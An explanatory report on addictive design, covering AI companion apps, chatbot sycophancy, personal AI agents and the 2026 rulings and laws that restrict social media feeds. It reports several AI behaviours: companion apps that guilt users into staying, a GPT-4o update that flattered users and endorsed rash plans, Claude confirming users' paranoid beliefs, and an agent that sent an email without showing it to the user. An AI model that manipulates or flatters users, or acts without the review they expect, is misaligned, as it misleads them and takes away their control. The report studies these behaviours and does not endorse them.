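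Some companion apps try more openly to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells to popular apps and found that the apps answered roughly four in ten with a manipulative message. Some messages made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something the user would miss. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment.

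Many of those extra messages may have been short, and an angry reply is hardly a sign of attachment. The chatbot's replies also made people more likely to say they would leave the app for good. Still, the tactic is more like a feed's autoplay than anything an autopilot does, because it starts when the user tries to stop.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. One cause is the way developers train chatbots. They show people two replies, ask which is better and train a second model to predict the choice. This second model gives every reply a score. In the standard method, the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply:

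chance = 1/(1 + e^(−gap))

Training can turn raters' mild preference for flattery into consistent flattery by a chatbot. Suppose someone shares a weak business plan, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that praises it to one that explains its flaws. The praise then scores about 0.4 higher than the criticism. A chatbot trained hard enough to maximise its score would praise the plan nearly every time, although 40% of the raters preferred the criticism.

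In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering and endorsed people's anger and rash plans. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, along with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial seemed to like it.

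Users give a thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply, before they have quit the job or sent the message that the chatbot encouraged. This limits its value as a training target, though it seems better than a click because the user means to express approval. Developers now also use other training methods, including written principles. The quick withdrawal shows that a company can have reasons to avoid flattery even when users enjoy it.

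### When people hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often conversations go wrong in this way. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They looked for distorted beliefs about reality, moral judgements handed over to the AI, and personal decisions or actions handed over to it.

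Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Usually Claude had confirmed what the user already believed, for example that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, rather than inventing something. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

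Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in even fewer conversations. In about one in 5,600, someone seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude drafted, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Others asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

These rates are probably too low, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly. On the other hand, an AI classified the conversations, and a conversation that carries a risk may do no harm. Even a low rate matters when a chatbot is widely used. With 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorting beliefs.

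Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is the clearest evidence that training on user approval could make the problem worse, though it comes from Anthropic's account of its own product and doesn't show that Anthropic's training had that effect. Risky conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models or the people rating them had changed.

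### Regretting an email that was well written

Personal agents act on their user's behalf in the outside world. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, sometimes without waiting for a request. In October, Meta's chief executive said the company's rival agent, Muse, had attracted more than 10 million people in the US and Canada within a month and a half.

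Connecting an account to an agent can easily grant more access than the task needs. Someone who lets an agent into their mailbox to find one receipt may also have let it read and answer everything else. The company's incentives also depend on how it earns money. A subscription gives it little reason to make each errand longer, but commissions on the agent's purchases would give it a reason to favor sellers that pay it, like a travel agent paid by a hotel.

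*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) examines how people feel after delegating to an AI agent. Twenty computer science students gave five tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and rated each task from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
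| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a final assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases like this, where an agent does the job competently but takes a step the user wouldn't have allowed. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but the students felt much less need for the agent to ask first, probably because they could check the result themselves before submitting.

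The email also got the lowest rating for success, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about its quality. It came from a test account, which probably made the students less anxious than a real one would have. Previewing every action would bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. The students seem to have wanted a preview only before actions that other people would see and that nobody could undo.

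This kind of regret is easier to deal with than regret over a feed, because the user knows at once which action was wrong and the maker can add a confirmation step without losing much.

### Didn't people say the same about calculators?

Parents and teachers were mostly wrong to worry that calculators would leave children unable to do arithmetic. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, although heavy use seemed to hold back children of about nine. Satellite navigation has probably made people worse at finding their own way, but few of them mind. Sharma and colleagues say that losing the ability to navigate by the stars is harmless to someone who has GPS.

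This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks losing a skill is always harmful. AI also has large benefits to weigh against the lost skills. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found noticeably more polyps with it, and patients presumably care more about that than about how well their doctor would do without it. The students who regretted the email still expected agents to save them time.

But a calculator is almost never wrong, so its user has little need to check it. An AI assistant makes mistakes that only someone with the relevant skill will notice, and the programmers who had an assistant scored furthest below the others on questions about finding errors. They are like a pilot who must take over from an autopilot after years of watching it. If AI becomes as dependable at programming as a calculator is at long division, this objection will mostly stop applying to programmers. It would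 still apply to pupils, who need some grasp of a subject before they can tell a good question from a bad one.

The comparison with calculators also leaves out attachment. A calculator gives the same answer whether or not its owner likes it, while a companion chatbot might be more like a friend who always agrees. Such a friend can comfort someone who is isolated, and Fang and colleagues cite earlier research in which short-term chatbot use reduced loneliness. Finding out whether that comfort lasts, or makes it easier to avoid other people, would take a trial that follows lonely people for much longer than a month and gives some of them no chatbot.

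## What changes to attention-capturing design have been ordered or tested?

Between March and August 2026, a Los Angeles jury became the first in the US to hold a major social media company liable for designing an addictive platform, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to limit how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook, and Meta agreed to similar limits in 47 states. Researchers have tested few of these measures on teenagers, and some similar measures have had very little effect.

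### Separating design from content in Los Angeles

The plaintiff in Los Angeles was a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the apps' design had made her use compulsive and damaged her mental health. Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers built the case on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for the posts and videos she had seen.

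The jury had to decide whether each company had been negligent in designing its platform or in failing to warn of the danger, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. In March 2026 it found against both Meta and YouTube, awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok had settled before the trial (Negreiro and Anaç, *Addictive design on online platforms*, 2026). In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

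Design and content are hard to separate, because few people would stay awake to scroll through dull videos, even with infinite scroll. The distinction still makes sense, since the same videos might have done less harm with a stopping point after each one. Nobody could test how the plaintiff's childhood would have gone with that change, so the jury had to infer the answer from internal documents and expert testimony. The "substantial factor" standard is also fairly easy to meet, since a cause can qualify without being the main one.

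### Ninety hours a month in New Mexico

In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico's case against Meta found that the company had misled people about the safety of its platforms. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million, according to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed with the state's claim that the platforms were also a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment.

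PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* reports that the judge also limited under-18s to 90 hours a month and required warnings on the platforms and restrictions on AI chatbots. The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the features. According to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*, the order also restricts notifications, and Meta plans to appeal.

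The evidence about Meta's intentions was strong. One internal slide from 2020 had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". A 2022 presentation included an estimate that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

The evidence about harm was weaker. An expert for the state estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. He based this on a review of the medical literature and a 2023 survey, adjusting for other risks the survey had recorded. A survey taken at one time can't easily separate cause from effect. The ruling doesn't settle the scientific question, because a judge has to decide on the evidence available.

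Biedscheid rejected several of the state's requests. He called age verification the key to making the platforms safe for adolescents, but concluded that a federal privacy law prevented him from ordering Meta to collect data from young children to check their ages. He also thought strict checks on one company would push children to its rivals. According to *Meta faces 567m penalty over teen mental health harms*, he did not order changes to the recommendation algorithm because they would probably raise free-speech and Section 230 problems.

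That leaves out a goal shared with the user, the condition that feeds most clearly fail to meet. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on algorithms, had testified that Meta could ask users more often what they value and judge its changes over longer periods. Teenagers in New Mexico will instead be limited to an average of three hours a day on a feed that can still rank posts by engagement.

### The settlement that ended the states' trial

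A much larger trial began on 18 August in a federal court in California and lasted eight days. A coalition of states accused Meta of knowingly designing features that drive compulsive use by children. Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), reports that Meta agreed to pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion and to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

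Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps, with compulsory pauses after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. The apps are blocked from midnight to 6 a.m. A parent can lift both the daily limit and the night block, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), although Minnesota calls the daily limit a "hard cap". Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, block notifications by default at night and during school hours, and offer a feed that isn't personalised.

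If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Until they do, teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok. Comparable terms would leave them fewer alternatives, which partly answers Biedscheid's worry about rivals.

A two-hour limit will also leave most teenagers' use unchanged. In a 2023 Gallup survey, US teenagers reported spending an average of slightly under an hour a day on Instagram, though the average doesn't show how much time the heaviest users spend, and they are the most likely to need a limit.

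### Is a personalised feed a form of speech?

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, goes further because it regulates ranking. It bars platforms from showing minors "addictive feeds" (those personalised from their past behaviour) unless a parent consents. It also sets a default limit of one hour a day, and from 2027 platforms must assess whether each user is a minor. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show people is speech protected by the First Amendment.

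*A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treats content moderation as protected expression. Davila agreed that banning posts about self-harm expresses a value. But a platform that recommends cat videos is predicting that the user will watch them, not expressing a view about cats, so he called the feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

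The mirror is an imperfect comparison because a company like X can reorder a feed by changing the weights it gives to likes and replies, even if the user's interests stay the same. This could help the platforms, since the more a feed reflects a company's choices, the more it resembles an editor's work. But a company that sets a weight to increase replies still expresses no view about what the replies say. The Supreme Court expressly left open the case of feeds that respond only to how users behave, so higher courts may disagree with Davila.

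In 2025 a federal appeals court allowed most of SB 976 to stand but ruled on First Amendment grounds against its restriction on showing minors how many likes a post has. Meta has now accepted a similar restriction in its settlement, which suggests that states can obtain by agreement some changes that they can't impose by law.

### TikTok and "autopilot mode"

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to their users' physical and mental wellbeing, though it doesn't mention addictive design. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against those platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced these risks.

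In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said that constantly "rewarding" users with new videos shifts their brains into "autopilot mode". The phrase loosely describes habit and scrolling without a stopping point, whereas a pilot who engages a real autopilot has chosen where to go.

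The Commission's practical criticisms are easier to test. It said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users can easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools. It suggested that TikTok gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

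Two more preliminary findings followed, one in July on the protection of minors and one on 6 November on "rabbit holes". According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed can endlessly supply videos about sadness or body image to someone who watches them. All three findings were still preliminary three days later, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

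### Europe's proposed off switch

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply to adults as well as children. It would bar businesses of any kind from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and allow fines of up to 6% of turnover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would also let users turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The act and the KIDS Act, proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026).

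Neither proposal is law yet, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on them. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) think the proposed Digital Fairness Act turns many valuable ideas into legal language but needs clarification in places. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that it leaves too much responsibility with users.

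An off switch lets people who like autoplay keep it, but it helps only those who find the switch and leave autoplay off. Most of the adults in the time-limit experiment by Allcott and his co-authors used such controls, but researchers guided them, and a company that profits from longer sessions has little reason to guide its users. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without profiling, because its apps kept switching them back to the personalised one.

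### Manipulative AI and companion chatbots

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their ability to make an informed decision, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A recommender system could in principle break this rule, but most feeds tempt their users openly, and twenty minutes of unwanted scrolling is probably not significant harm. A second ban, with the same threshold for harm, covers systems that exploit people made vulnerable by age, disability or poverty.

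Two US states regulate companion chatbots directly. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a reminder at least every three hours that the user is not talking to a human. California requires similar reminders, with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors.

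A reminder every three hours would have reached hardly anyone in the four-week ChatGPT trial, where participants averaged about five minutes a day. It might reach someone who talks to a companion chatbot all evening, but neither law expressly bars the chatbot from making that person feel guilty for leaving. An early version of California's bill would have restricted giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

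### Why protect only minors?

Most of the US measures apply only to people under 18, although adults overuse feeds too. This limit avoids most of the objection to overriding people's choices, but the measures still affect adults. Platforms must estimate every user's age to identify teenagers, and some adults will have to prove theirs.

Uncertainty about whether social media harms mental health is a stronger reason to reject some measures than others. If social media turns out to have little effect on depression, a night block will have kept teenagers from some late conversations with friends for little gain. A rule that lets people switch off autoplay would still be worth having, because they may want to spend less time watching even if they were never ill.

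### Removing autoplay and adding a pause

Turning autoplay off seems to reduce viewing. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner, Ulloa and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of 76 US Netflix users to disable it. That group watched roughly 20 minutes less a day than the others, in shorter sessions. Participants disagreed about whether autoplay does more good than harm, so some would presumably turn it back on. The sample was small, and an episode of a series is far longer than a clip in a feed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to TikTok.

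A pause before an app opens also looks promising. When people try to open an app they have selected in advance, such as Instagram, the app one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. They abandoned 36% of their attempts, and by the sixth week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The researchers estimate that openings fell by 57% overall.

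These people had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and there was no comparison group, so the effect on an average user is probably smaller. A second experiment with 500 people helps explain why the pause works. The option to back out reduced use the most and the delay also helped, but a message asking people to reflect made no clear difference. This fits the idea that many visits begin with a cue instead of a decision. It also suggests that Meta's pauses will work better if they offer teenagers an easy way to leave.

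### Time limits that hold and limits that don't

Time limits can work when people choose them and can't cancel them on the spot, as in the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors.

TikTok introduced a much weaker version in 2023, which prompted teenagers after 60 minutes but let them continue by entering a passcode. In TikTok's own tests, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. Drivers who nudge the steering wheel to silence a warning similarly do the least that makes the interruption stop.

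South Korea and China have both imposed limits on minors' online gaming. From 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours as Meta's night block. One evaluation found that the ban increased their sleep by about a minute and a half a night, and the government later abolished it. From 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) analysed about 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming declined afterwards, though their data didn't identify which players were minors.

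Korean children could switch to games on their phones or log in with a parent's details. Meta's limits could fail in the same ways, since teenagers can use another app or lie about their age. The limits may work better if Meta reliably detects teenage accounts, and the settlement requires stronger age checks.

### Fewer notifications, and a different ranking

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) tested notification schedules on 237 smartphone users in India for two weeks. People whose notifications arrived in three batches a day felt less stressed, more productive and more in control than people who received them as usual. Those who got none were more anxious and more afraid of missing something. When participants in *Beyond the Buzz* (Dekker, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) switched off notifications for a week, their screen time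 didn't clearly change.

Facebook's analysts reported in 2022 that when the company sent people far fewer notifications, their visits fell at first, but after a year they were using the app slightly more than others and were more satisfied. If that is right, restricting notifications can benefit users without reducing the time they spend on the app, and the results of an experiment lasting a few weeks could be misleading about the long-run effect on time spent.

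Changing how a feed is ranked has a larger effect on time spent. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with Meta before and after the 2020 US election, giving more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram either the usual feed or a newest-first feed for three months. The newest-first feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth. It also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and some Instagram users spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

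The researchers assigned those feeds, so the results don't show what happens when users choose their own. People may also spend less time on a newest-first feed because it is worse. The Twitter users in the experiment by Milli and colleagues slightly preferred the engagement-based ranking overall. Lyngs and colleagues (2020) removed Facebook's news feed for two weeks for some of 58 students. The removal helped those students stay on task during that time, but some worried about missing information.

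### Which orders have evidence behind them?

The table matches the main measures with the closest test of each.

| Measure | Who requires or wants it | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily time limit | Meta settlement, New Mexico, SB 976 | Limits that adults set for themselves | 22 minutes less a day over 12 weeks |
| Pauses during use | Meta settlement, European Commission | Pause before an app opens | 57% fewer openings after six weeks, with no comparison group |
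| Night block | Meta settlement | South Korea's ban on night-time gaming | About 1.5 minutes more sleep |
| Fewer notifications | Meta settlement, New Mexico | Three batches a day; none for a week | Better mood with batches; no clear change in screen time with none |
| Feed without personalisation | SB 976 by default, Meta settlement as an option | Newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram | About a fifth and a tenth less time |
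| No autoplay or infinite scroll | European Commission | Netflix without autoplay | Roughly 20 minutes less a day |

SB 976's default feed has the best evidence that it would reduce use, because the experiment behind it was large, randomised and carried out on the platforms themselves. There is good evidence that a daily limit reduces use among adults who want one, but a teenager who didn't ask for a limit has more reason to get around it. The night block has the weakest support. The table has no comparable test of infinite scroll, which critics mention more than almost any other feature, because the Netflix viewers who turned autoplay off were choosing episodes rather than scrolling through a feed.

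Of the examples so far, only the two Asian gaming laws and TikTok's prompt focused on children. Hiniker and colleagues (2018) also studied children, giving 24 preschoolers a video player with and without autoplay. With autoplay, the children watched for longer, were less likely to stop on their own, and needed their parents to step in more often. This result is in the same direction as the one for adults on Netflix, though preschoolers are a poor guide to how teenagers will behave.

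The settlement could produce better evidence. CyberInsider reports that an independent auditor and the states will assess how well the new features work, and that Meta will give a new research foundation data from users who consent. Teenagers who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. Meta could avoid this problem by giving the 15-minute pause to a randomly chosen half of its teenage users a few months before the rest, then comparing how long the teenagers in each group sleep, how much time they spend on other apps and whether they want to keep the pause.
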